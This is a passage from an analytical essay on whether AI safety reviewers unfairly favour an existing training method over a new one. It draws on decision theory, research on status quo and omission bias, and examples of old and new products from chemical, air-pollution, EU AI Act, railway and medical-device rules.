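Ignorance about A also has opposite effects under the two rules. If the reviewers learn that A's record is even weaker evidence about long tasks than they had thought, and widen A's range in both directions, A's worst case gets worse and the maxmin rule favours B more strongly. But A's best case gets better, which makes B harder to justify under Bewley's rule, so a laboratory that followed that rule could make A harder to replace by knowing less about it.

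Bewley gives two practical arguments for inertia. The first is that it stops people from being exploited through a series of trades. Someone who can't rank her options and chooses among them haphazardly might pay a little for each exchange until she was back where she started, with less money. But a laboratory can avoid such cycles without demanding that B be better under every admissible probability. For example, it could require new evidence before it reopens a decision. The second argument is that inertia makes life simpler because people change their plans less often. The laboratory can estimate this benefit and add it to the 0.5 units for switching. If the reviewers have done that and still demand that B win under every admissible probability, they are giving A an extra advantage without a reason.

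Someone who accepts inertia still has to say what the status quo is. In Bewley's first version, new alternatives arrive unexpectedly, and the decision-maker compares them with what she had been planning to do. If the laboratory had already planned to retire A after the next model, that plan is the status quo, and keeping A for five more years is a new proposal that needs its own justification.

B is also foreseeable, since researchers propose new training methods all the time. Bewley gives an example of someone failing to plan for a foreseeable option. A borrower ignores a small chance that someone will later offer him insurance against a low income. He borrows an amount that makes sense without insurance, then declines the offer when it comes because buying is not clearly an improvement. If he had planned to borrow slightly more and buy a little insurance if he could, he would have been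 better off under every probability he considered possible. Similarly, a laboratory that builds all its tools around A may later find that switching isn't worth it, even though small preparations for a successor would have made it worthwhile.

### Side effects on both sides

The example has only one kind of harm, but a change that reduces one risk often affects others. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener named the study of these effects risk tradeoff analysis. They distinguish the target risk, which someone is trying to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the attempt creates. An analyst should estimate both before recommending the change.

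Abdukadirov (2013), in *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation*, argues that US agencies make this comparison too rarely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, stricter airport screening led about 6% of passengers to drive instead of fly. Driving is about nine times as deadly per mile. He cites an estimate that the inconvenience of flying led to more than 100 road deaths in the last quarter of 2002. The agency responsible for screening had been looking at terrorism, the risk it was assigned to address.

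Abdukadirov also uses air bags as an example. By 1996 they had saved at least 1,664 lives in the United States, by the road safety agency's estimate, and had killed at least 32 children. The total strongly favours air bags but hides a shift of risk from adults to children. Later research estimated that air bags reduced deaths by 24% among adults and increased them by 34% among children under ten. Abdukadirov says the agency relied on crash tests with a dummy the size of an adult man. These tests may have been less varied than those the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

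In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Rascoff and Revesz argue that the method is one-sided because analysts look for side harms but not for side benefits ("ancillary benefits"). For example, stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to reduce air pollution, but they also greatly reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Aspirin, first used as a painkiller, turned out to help prevent heart attacks. Rascoff and Revesz find no convincing reason to think that side benefits are rarer than side harms, so an analyst who counts only the harms will be biased against regulation. They argue that the courts and the White House office that reviews regulations make this bias worse, and they want agencies to look for both kinds of effect.

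Abdukadirov replies that agencies already count side benefits, because doing so strengthens their case for regulating, and that they have strong incentives to overlook side harms. His publisher, the Mercatus Center, describes itself as a source of market-oriented ideas. He also wrote a decade after Rascoff and Revesz, and practice may have changed in that time. He concedes that no study has measured how often regulators face such tradeoffs, so neither side can show which kind of effect agencies miss more often. But both accounts give reviewers a reason to ask who listed the side effects and what outcome that person wanted.

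When two options are close, a one-sided list of effects can decide between them. Over three years, B's total was 11.9 and A's was 12.0, so B was better because its total was lower. If B also slows the laboratory's response to complaints, adding 0.1 units a year, its total rises to 12.2 and A is better. If B also spares raters from reading disturbing material, subtracting 0.2 units a year, its total falls to 11.6 and B is better again.

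Some side effects are also better supported than others. Rascoff and Revesz divide side harms into four kinds. In a direct tradeoff, the measure causes the new harm, as when B's second model makes a mistake that human raters would not. The other three depend on a longer chain of events with a weaker causal link. People may substitute something worse, like the travellers who drove. They may feel safe and take less care (a "lulling effect"). Or the measure may cost so much that people have less to spend on protecting their health. Rascoff and Revesz have serious doubts about how analysts establish the last two. If a reviewer argues that staff will trust B too much and stop checking its models, the others should ask for evidence that this has happened before, and ask whether staff already trust A too much.

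### The two-column review

The simplest way to avoid a one-sided comparison is to answer the same questions about both methods and write the answers side by side. The form below gives the invented laboratory's answers.

| Question | If the laboratory stays with A | If it switches to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence.** What has anyone shown about the method in its planned use? | Years of checks on short answers, none on long tasks | One experiment on a small model |
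| **Exposure.** How many models will it train before the next review? | All of them | Two in the trial, then all of them if it passes |
| **Worst case.** How high could the yearly chance of an incident plausibly be? | 13%, if raters are missing harmful steps | 15%, if B has the hidden flaw |
| **Detection.** How would staff find out that it was failing? | From an incident, or an audit that nobody has ordered | From the trial, which catches about 80% of flaws |
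| **Reversal.** What could they do then? | Switch to B, if anyone still knows how it works | Go back to A, if the raters are still available |

The answers supply most of the numbers for the calculation. Those on evidence and the worst case determine the possible incident rates and their probabilities. The answer on exposure determines how many models or years to count, the one on detection gives the trial's error rates, and the one on reversal affects how long the laboratory would be stuck with a bad choice. If the reviewers can't put a number on an answer, they can at least see whether they have been stricter with one method than with the other. In this form, the worst cases are similar, and the laboratory has a better plan for discovering a flaw in B than in A.

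"Unknown" is acceptable in either column, but it has to count the same in both. The reviewers shouldn't count an unknown against B and ignore one in A. They should also agree beforehand on what would make them switch. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual sequence of risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses the risks. Here the criterion might be that B passes the trial and the reviewers then put the chance of a flaw below 10%. If they set the criterion after seeing the results, they could choose one that favours the method they already preferred.

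The form may double the work at first, but staff need to fill in A's column properly only once. They can then update it for each later proposal instead of reviewing A from scratch whenever someone has a new idea, and a minor proposal may not need the form at all. The calculation also limits how much effort is justified, since an audit of A was worth at most 0.87 units in the example. If A's column is nearly empty and the proposal is a serious one, the easiest next step may be to sample a few hundred of A's long tasks and have experts read them.

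The reviewers also need to decide who fills in the form. B's sponsors know B best and want it to pass, while the staff who run A know A's faults and may not want to write them down. The laboratory could have each group draft the column on its own method and the other group check it. B's sponsors would then have good reason to ask what happened in A's long tasks, and A's staff to ask what the trial would miss.

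## Do reviewers see risk only in the new option?

The two-column form works only if reviewers hold both methods to the same standard. Psychologists have described two biases that could prevent this. People with status quo bias prefer the present option because it is the present one. People with omission bias judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. Both biases, as seen in laboratory studies, would favour A, because A is in use now and will stay in use if nobody does anything.

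### Experiments on the status quo

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students, questionnaires about imaginary decisions. Some saw a neutral list of options, while others saw the same options with one labelled as the current arrangement. In one question, a highway safety commission had to divide its research budget between safer cars and safer roads. The table shows how many students chose each split when the question offered four.

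| Cars / roads | When it was the current split | When no split was current | When another split was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 30% / 70% | 54% | 39% | 28% |
| 60% / 40% | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50% / 50% | 32% | 21% | 24% |

Every split was chosen most often when it was the current one. Across all the questions of this type, the difference between the first and last columns was significant at the 10% level in 31 of 54 cases. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also fitted a formula to the results. When another option is current, an option's share is 0.83 times its share in the neutral version, and when the option itself is current, its share is about 17 percentage points higher than that. If this held for safety reviewers, B would need about 60% support in a neutral comparison to win half the votes against A.

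The evidence was weaker when students' own earlier choices became the status quo. They picked an aircraft fleet for an airline in two successive years, under different business forecasts. Only two of the four versions showed a significant effect. In the clearest one, 87% of students who began with a good forecast chose a large fleet, compared with 66% of those who had first chosen a fleet for a bad year.

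More than 30 years later, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. The effect was strongest for the question on the safety budget. In both experiments, the odds of choosing a split were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current split as when another split was. The questions on investments and college jobs also supported the original finding, though not every comparison was significant. The question about the colour of a new car gave little or no support.

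Xiao and colleagues suggest that people saw no cost or uncertainty in changing the colour of a car but could imagine some in the other questions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had noted that the budget question gave students little information, so a student might keep the current split, assuming the commission had picked it for a good reason. The strongest result in the replication therefore comes from a question in which keeping the current split may have been sensible. A reviewer who keeps A may be making the same assumption, which is reasonable only if somebody chose A carefully for its current use.

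### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease, but its side effects kill some children. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they thought the government should still require vaccination. The vaccine would save lives overall at any rate below 10 in 10,000, but 23% of the students would accept no vaccine deaths, 57% set the limit between 1 and 8, and only 9% set it at 9 or 10.

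Some of them may simply have disliked compulsion. Another version of the question suggests that this isn't the full explanation. It kept the compulsion and the price but specified that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. The share who accepted 9 deaths rose to 47%. Many students apparently cared whether the vaccine killed a child who would otherwise have lived, even when it saved more children than it killed. Reviewers would face a similar choice with B. If it halved incidents, some of the remaining ones would harm people whom A would not have harmed.

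The students also treated missing information about the two options differently. In another experiment, Ritov and Baron told them that a small group of children was vulnerable to the vaccine and that no available test could identify the group. The overall death rate stayed the same, but 12 students became less willing to vaccinate and two became more willing. When the group was vulnerable to the disease instead, four became less willing and four more willing. A repeat with 30 other students gave a similar result. When the hidden group was vulnerable to the vaccine, 18 became less likely to vaccinate and three more likely. When it was vulnerable to the disease, eight became less likely and ten more likely. These students held an unknown against acting but ignored a similar unknown about doing nothing, the same mistake as counting "unknown" in B's column but not in A's.

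The size of the effect is harder to establish. In another of the experiments, 40 students considered a vaccine that killed 10 in 100,000 children. On average, they said they would vaccinate only if the disease killed more than 2,584 in 100,000. But a single answer of 100,000 would add 2,500 to that average, so it is a poor guide to what a typical student answered. Ritov and Baron also describe earlier work by Spranca, Minsk and Baron that suggests a smaller effect. Subjects considered a treatment with a 15% chance of death for a disease with a 20% chance of death. In 13% of cases, they chose no treatment because they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths.

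Later researchers have disputed how much omission bias explains. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question whether it explains parents' reluctance to vaccinate. In *No Evidence that Omission and Confirmation Biases Affect the Perception and Recall*, Jiménez, Tehrani and Mesoudi report a negative result for vaccine information, though what people remember about vaccines differs from what they decide. The moral judgement underlying omission bias has held up better. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful preregistered replication of one of Spranca's experiments. Its 313 participants rated harm through action as more immoral than harm through inaction, and assigned more responsibility for it.

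### Which of the two habits matters more?

Most experiments on the status quo can't separate a preference for the current option from a preference for doing nothing, because keeping the current option means doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two by inventing cases in which the current option would end unless somebody objected. Fifty students chose between pairs of arrangements, such as two student loan plans. The experimenters varied which arrangement was current and which one required pressing a particular key.

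When a student's choice depended on which option required action, it favoured inaction 72% of the time. When it depended on which option was current, it favoured the current one 51% of the time, no better than chance. In a smaller experiment with 25 students, people lost an option they had preferred in 27% of the relevant cases because they failed to object. Only 10% of the relevant cases involved an objection made to keep a current option they had liked less.

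On this evidence, much of A's advantage may come from continuing without anyone's signature. If the laboratory's contract with its raters ended in June and B replaced them automatically, reviewers who prefer inaction would let B in. Ritov and Baron suggest the neutral remedy of requiring a decision either way, so that someone would have to sign for another year of A. This might not remove the whole bias, since 62% of the changed choices still favoured the current option when the students had to press a key for either one. Xiao and colleagues also cite evidence that the two biases can operate independently.

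### Do experts behave like this?

None of these experiments tested people who review AI systems for safety, and students with 20 minutes for a questionnaire are poor substitutes for them. Reviewers could be less biased because they know the subject, have colleagues to argue with, and may have to live with the result. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected stronger effects outside the laboratory, because people in organisations have habits, policies and past commitments to defend. Their experiments also always named an alternative, whereas people at work may not notice that they have a decision to make.

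The closest evidence on expert reviewers comes from medical research. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at a leading university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise. The random assignment matters most for the effect of expertise, because evaluators couldn't have chosen weaker proposals in their own field.

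This shows that experts can mark down novelty, but it applies only partly to safety review. The evaluators judged how promising the research was rather than how much harm it might do, and they had no existing system to compare it with. The scores also don't show how the research would have turned out, so low scores for novel proposals could have been correct if such projects fail more often. The finding about expertise may be just as useful to the laboratory. The staff who run A may be B's harshest critics because they know enough to spot B's weaknesses, so somebody equally knowledgeable should look for weaknesses in A.

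Studies of self-driving cars do compare a new system with an existing one. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged self-driving cars and others judged cars with human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerable. If the reviewers required B to be four times as safe as A, which has a 4% yearly chance of an incident, B's chance could be no higher than 1%, and even a B with no hidden flaw would only just pass.

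Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, traced this demand partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. A driver with half the average crash risk would be worse off in a car that was only as safe as the average driver, so she could reasonably insist on one twice as safe. But many drivers who believe they are better than average are wrong. Similarly, staff may believe that their own supervision makes A safer than its record elsewhere suggests, and the reviewers can ask them for evidence.

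These respondents were members of the public thinking about cars. Unlike safety reviewers, they had no duty to compare total deaths. Rejecting a car that is twice as safe as human drivers because it isn't four times as safe leaves people exposed to the higher risk of human driving until a better car arrives.

A laboratory could test this directly by giving its reviewers the same file on two methods, telling half of them that method A is in use and half that method B is, and comparing the verdicts. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula, when two options are evenly matched, 59% of people choose the one already in use and 41% choose the other. If the effect were that large, the test would need about 130 reviewers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few laboratories have that many, so several would have to pool their reviewers or have each one judge several pairs.

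### Good reasons to stay

A reviewer who prefers A isn't necessarily biased. Switching costs are the most obvious alternative explanation, and health insurance data show how easily people can confuse them with bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied the health plans of 9,185 Harvard employees in 1986. The standard Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan had dominated in 1980, before newer plans became available. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had this plan, compared with 23% of recent joiners. Only a few per cent of employees changed plans in a typical year.

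Samuelson and Zeckhauser concluded that the older employees were biased towards the plan they already had. But some of them may have had a doctor they would lose by joining a different kind of plan. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that kept the free choice of doctor, almost the same proportion of old and new employees had it. That fits the idea that many had stayed for their doctors, although a familiar name and an easy comparison could also explain it. The laboratory's reviewers can avoid this confusion by writing down the disadvantages of switching, as in the earlier calculation, and then not counting them again as a general feeling that A is safer.

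Another good reason to prefer A is that the staff who run it may know things they have never written down, such as that raters miss more errors late in the day or that a certain kind of question always needs a second opinion. A reviewer who trusts them may be right to prefer A even if the documents favour B. But staff can usually describe such knowledge when asked, and the reviewers can then add it to A's column. This reason is much weaker if nobody can name anything the staff know, or if their knowledge concerns short answers and the laboratory now trains models for long tasks.

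### When approvals attract more blame than delays

Reviewers may also choose A because they have more to lose personally from approving B. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of parents who would never leave a sleeping baby alone for 15 minutes to run an errand, but would take it along in the car. The drive is arguably about ten times as dangerous, but the parents would feel far guiltier if the baby died in a fire at home than in a car crash, because taking a child in the car is normal. A is the normal choice in the laboratory, so a reviewer who approves B is open to blame that nobody would face for keeping A another year.

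In the earlier one-year example, the laboratory loses 2.5 units if it rejects a sound B and 11.5 if it adopts a flawed one, which is why the break-even chance of a flaw was about 18%. Suppose that the reviewer would bear the full blame for a bad approval but only a tenth of the blame for a bad rejection. Her break-even chance would be about 2%. Even if she were rational and had no attachment to A, she would reject many methods that the laboratory ought to adopt.

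Drug regulation is the standard example of this problem, because people seldom know that they were harmed by the rejection of a good drug, and the same is true of a good training method. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what balance between approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones would do patients the least harm. A conventional trial limits the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%. Lowering that limit means rejecting more drugs that work, unless the trial is larger. They calculated the best limit for 25 of the most lethal diseases, using American data on the burden of each.

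For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, which makes the usual standard about ten times too strict. For prostate cancer the best limit was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard is too lenient. Unequal blame may explain the strictness for pancreatic cancer but not the leniency for prostate cancer. The results fit better with a regulator that applies one conventional number to very different diseases, though the calculation doesn't measure anyone's motives.

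AI reviewers can use this study's method without using its numbers. They should require more evidence when wrongly approving a new method would do much more damage than wrongly rejecting it, and less when A is already causing serious harm. A laboratory can also reduce the personal imbalance by recording who decided to keep A, on what evidence, and when the decision expires. If raters then miss a harmful step in a long task, someone will check that decision too.

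### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to look for status quo bias by argument rather than experiment. When someone objects that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad overall, the test is to ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If the objector thinks it would, they are claiming that the present level is at or near the best one, and should explain why. If they can't, they have reason to suspect status quo bias.

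Suppose the laboratory already lets the second model rate 10% of answers, while people rate the rest. B's sponsors propose 30%, and the reviewers think this would make the trained models less safe. When the chair asks about cutting the share to zero, they think that would be worse too. If staff tried several shares and 10% gave the safest models, the reviewers have a good reason to keep it there. If the laboratory chose 10% because that was all the computing budget allowed in the first year, it would be a remarkable coincidence for 10% to be the safest share.

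A plain choice between A and B has no opposite direction, so reviewers have to adapt the test. They can imagine that B has been in use for years and that someone now proposes A. With the earlier figures, staying with A for one year has an expected loss of 4.0, and switching to B has one of 4.3. If B were in use, staying with it would have an expected loss of 3.8, and switching to A would have one of 4.5, assuming that this switch also added 0.5. Keeping whichever method is in use is therefore consistent, because the difference between them is smaller than the loss added by switching. Over ten years, B has the lower expected loss from either starting point, so a reviewer who still kept A would need some other reason.

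Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs and the risks of change can justify keeping the status quo. They designed a second version, the double reversal test, for objectors who give such reasons. They applied it to a proposal to raise human intelligence. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a treatment would exactly offset it. Years later the chemical disappears, so the treatment will now leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Someone who would have accepted the treatment and wouldn't reverse it now has little reason to oppose the original proposal.

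Suppose the laboratory's raters are tired and about to let more harmful answers through. The laboratory adds checks by the second model to keep safety at its old level. A year later it hires more raters, so it could drop the checks and still keep safety at that level. Reviewers who would now keep the checks should ask why they once opposed adding them to A. They may reasonably reply that they have since watched the checks work for a year. The test can reveal bias only if the reviewers imagine that they learned nothing during that year, which is hard to do.

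The philosopher Jacob Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that a preference for the status quo need not be irrational. He thinks it can be reasonable to favour a valuable thing because it exists, even over a slightly better replacement, as people do with old buildings and friendships. This does little to support keeping A, since a laboratory values a training method for the models it produces. The argument might have more force if replacing A would end a practice that people value for its own sake, such as giving humans a say in how models behave.

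The test also detects only one kind of mistake. A reviewer who welcomes almost any change will pass easily, because she never claims that the present arrangement is best.

### The pull towards the new

Reviewers can be too generous to B as well as too strict. Ritov and Baron point out that omission bias reverses when subjects see the decision-maker as responsible for the people affected, so that they favour action over inaction. A safety reviewer has that kind of responsibility, so her bias could be the opposite of the one found in the vaccination experiments.

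Financial interests often favour the new option. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed research comparing drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturer-sponsored studies were about 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to test their more promising products. An AI developer that tests its own model before selling it has a similar interest in the result, and reviewers it employs may share that interest.

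People also tend to be optimistic about what they have built. The reliability assessments for new rockets and the safety analysis of the Therac-25 both show that professional engineers can greatly underestimate the risks of a new system, though they don't show how optimistic AI researchers are. Reviewers can then enter such an estimate in B's column as if it were evidence.

People may be reluctant to abandon a new project, as well as an old system, because they have already spent money on it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite an investigation of the Teton Dam disaster, which found that the US Bureau of Reclamation had never stopped building a dam once work had begun, even when safety flaws came to light during construction. A laboratory that has spent two years developing B may find it just as hard to stop.

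Enthusiasm can also rest on a test that is too narrow. Coca-Cola replaced its old drink in the 1980s after people, including loyal customers, preferred the new one by a large margin in blind tastings. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that the old drink, once back on sale, outsold the new one by three to one. They blame the company's failure to recognise its customers' status quo bias. The company had also treated a good result on taste as proof that people would buy the drink, much as B's sponsors might treat a good score on short questions as proof that B is safe for long tasks.

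Nobody has shown which way AI safety reviewers lean, and the answer may depend on what they are reviewing. A new model is expected to bring in revenue, so reviewers are likely to face pressure to approve its release. They are likely to face the opposite pressure over a new training method that disrupts the staff and adds nothing customers can see, unless it is faster or cheaper than the old one. The same laboratory could be too quick to release new models and too slow to replace the methods that are supposed to make them safe. Before a review, the chair can ask who gains if the new option passes and who gains if the existing one stays, and make sure that neither group is the only one estimating the probabilities.

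## How do laws and engineering rules treat what is already in use?

Unbiased reviewers can still produce a one-sided review if the rules they follow are one-sided. Lawmakers and engineers have written rules for old and new versions of the same product for decades, and these rules treat the old version in different ways. Some require a review of only the new version. Others make the old version the standard that the new one has to meet, or treat novelty as one of several reasons to examine a change closely. A few require an assessment of what will happen if nothing changes.

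### Screening the newcomer

*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) describes how the US government regulated new and old risks differently. The government mostly screened new risks, such as aircraft, nuclear plants and new pesticides, which meant a company needed permission before it started. For old risks, such as cars and coal, it set standards, and a company could carry on until an agency told it to do better. Huber calls the screeners gatekeepers and the standard setters exorcists.

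The two procedures place the burden of proof on different parties. A standard-setting agency needs evidence that a product is harmful, or a court will throw out the standard. A screening agency can reject a product simply for lack of information. Many products can't be shown to be either safe or harmful, and this system keeps the old ones legal while banning new ones.

The rules also differ in how they treat cost. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust that the agency estimated would leave 15% of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter limit would have threatened the industry. The nuclear regulator did not have to consider economic effects when it withheld a licence.

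Huber thought Congress accepted this double standard because keeping out a new product seems to do little harm, while cleaning up an old one costs its makers money and annoys customers who are used to it. Consumers also lose when an agency keeps out a safer product, but they don't know it.

His remedy was to compare a new product with whatever it would replace. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took ten years to approve the sweetener aspartame, while saccharin, which was thought to carry some risk, stayed on sale under a special Act of Congress. The FDA could not lawfully approve aspartame just because it was safer than saccharin. It also banned a plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. By law, it could not compare that risk with the risk of exploding glass bottles, which had injured tens of thousands of people a year.

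Huber also claimed that new technologies were "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replaced, but gave little evidence for this. The early failures of new rockets are a reason to doubt it. His proposal doesn't depend on the claim, though, since a fair comparison would also show when a new product was worse.

Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, replied mainly to a later article in which Huber accused the courts of the same bias and wanted them to defer to expert agencies. They agreed that a new technology might displace a greater risk, though they had already questioned the general faith in new technology in *The Un-Easy Case for Technological Optimism* (1985). They argued that Huber had overlooked the victims who never reach a court. Harm from a complex technology often appears late and is spread thinly over many people, none of whom can easily show who caused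 it. Each victim has little to gain from suing and good reason to wait for somebody else to sue. Even if juries favour the victims who do sue, the missing lawsuits may offset that bias.

Companies also have little incentive to prevent such harm voluntarily. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss in 20 years. The expected loss is $1 million, but at an interest rate of 10% it is worth only about $150,000 today, so a manager who considers only money won't spend more than that to prevent it. This is a good argument for reviewing products before they go on sale, but it applies equally to products already on sale, because their victims have the same trouble getting to court.

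Old products can also turn out to be harmful in ways nobody suspected, and a rule that screens only new ones would miss these cases. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, observes that most of the hardest environmental disputes of the past half century began when scientists discovered a new way for something familiar to do harm. They found, for example, that car exhaust causes smog and that CFC gases destroy ozone. By then cars and CFCs were widely used, and the industries that depended on them resisted controls. Parson expects newly discovered mechanisms of harm to predict trouble better than new technologies do.

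### What happened to old chemicals

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days beforehand. The EPA put about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce on an inventory, and companies could keep making them without a review. To restrict one of these, the EPA had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome way of controlling it.

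In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency hadn't shown that less burdensome measures would fail. The court also faulted it for not properly weighing the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes made without asbestos. Huber wanted this kind of comparison, but here requiring it protected the old hazard, because the agency trying to remove the hazard had to make the comparison.

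The Act was lenient towards old chemicals, but it was also less strict about new ones than his account suggests. It did not require companies to test a chemical before notifying the EPA, and companies could begin production if the agency did nothing for 90 days. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data.

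Congress changed both parts in 2016. The EPA now has to reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone makes it. It must also work through the old ones, choosing those with high priority and judging their risk without regard to cost. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA must have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at a time, and it normally has three years to finish each one. At 20 every three years, evaluating 1,000 chemicals would take 150 years, so most old chemicals will wait a long time. But the EPA must now evaluate some of them even when no company has proposed a replacement.

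### Why old plants stay open

Strict rules for new technology can make the risks of old technology last longer. Suppose an old power station emits 100 units of pollution a year. Under a moderate rule, its owner would replace it after five years with one that emits 40. Under a strict rule, the new station would emit only 10, but it would cost so much that the owner would wait 12 years.

| Period | Total under the moderate rule | Total under the strict rule |
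|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 780 | 1,200 |
| 20 years | 1,100 | 1,280 |
| 26 years | 1,340 | 1,340 |
| 30 years | 1,500 | 1,380 |

With these invented numbers, the strict rule causes more pollution for the first 26 years and less after that. A limit that also applied to the old station would avoid the problem.

The US Clean Air Act sets tougher limits for new plants than for existing ones, which let economists look for this effect. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 electric utilities and found that the difference in limits had delayed replacement, leaving the utilities with older equipment. They did not find that the extra age had significantly increased emissions.

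Existing plants can lose their exemption if a modification increases their emissions. List, Millimet and McHone (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, found that this rule discouraged factories in New York State from modifying their plants, but found little sign that it made dirty plants close sooner. An owner who fears losing the exemption has a reason to leave old equipment as it is, even if a modification would make it cleaner per unit of output.

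Old plants can still improve despite these effects. Parson cites estimates that deaths caused by pollution from American coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 because of tighter controls. The estimates come from an environmental campaign group, but the fall fits his wider point that regulation of familiar pollutants tends to start late and then catch up.

### AI systems already on the European market

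The EU's AI Act also treats old and new systems differently. It places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The EU AI Act's *Article 111* decides what happens to systems that are on the market before the duties begin:

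| System | Duties for existing systems |
|---|---|
| High-risk system for a listed use, such as recruitment, on the market before 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in its design |
| High-risk system in a product covered by certain EU product laws, such as a medical device, on the market before 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in its design |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if unchanged |
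| Part of one of the EU's large databases for borders and policing, in use before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video, on the market before 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for the duty to mark its output |

The Act's bans, such as those on certain kinds of manipulation, also apply to old systems. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which also have their own code of practice.

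Under the exemption in the first two rows, a company that sells one copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling copies of the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. Suppose one company launches a recruitment system in November 2027 and a competitor launches a safer one in January 2028. In 2032 the first company could still be selling its original system without meeting the high-risk duties, while the competitor would have had to meet them from the start. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, would apply to both.

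Before the 2026 amendment, the cut-off was 2 August 2026 in both cases. Postponing the duties gave companies another 16 months, or two years for AI in regulated products, to put systems on the market that will be exempt until someone significantly changes them.

Exempting existing AI systems from new duties can be justified, because applying the duties at once could force employers and hospitals to stop using systems they rely on before anyone can supply a replacement. AI companies also change their products often, so many systems may lose the exemption quickly. But a company that finds a fault in an exempt system may choose a small patch over a redesign that would trigger the duties, as factory owners put off modifications under the Clean Air Act. Nobody can yet measure how large this effect will be.

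The deadline for public authorities deals with the problem more directly. A benefits office can't keep an old high-risk system outside the rules indefinitely by leaving it unchanged, because the system's supplier has to meet the requirements by August 2030. These include managing the system's risks and documenting how it works, so the existing system's risk has to be assessed by a fixed date, whether or not anyone has proposed a better system.

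### At least as good as the old one

French railway engineers call the comparative test GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". The English name is GALE, "globally at least equivalent". According to Littlewood and colleagues, French law requires that a change leave safety at least equivalent to what it was before. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes the same principle for new transport systems.

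To apply it, engineers choose an existing system that does the same job, estimate the total risk of both systems in the same unit, and compare the totals, which is what "globally" means. Suppose an existing metro line is expected to cause 2.0 deaths a year, 1.2 from collisions and 0.8 from falls onto the track. A driverless line expected to cause 0.5 from collisions and 1.1 from falls would pass with a total of 1.6, although more people would be expected to die from falls. The principle alone doesn't require the engineers to add platform doors, though they might choose to.

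Nobody can apply GAMAB without estimating the old line's risk. But the rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether 2.0 deaths a year is acceptable, and if the proposal fails, the old line keeps running. Each improvement can still raise the standard, because the new line can become the reference for the next one.

The US route for many medical devices also compares new with old, but it can be satisfied without an estimate of the old device's risk. It is called 510(k), after a section of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer names a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market, and the FDA decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent":

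1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
2. If it also has the same technological characteristics, the FDA can find it equivalent.
3. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must supply data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

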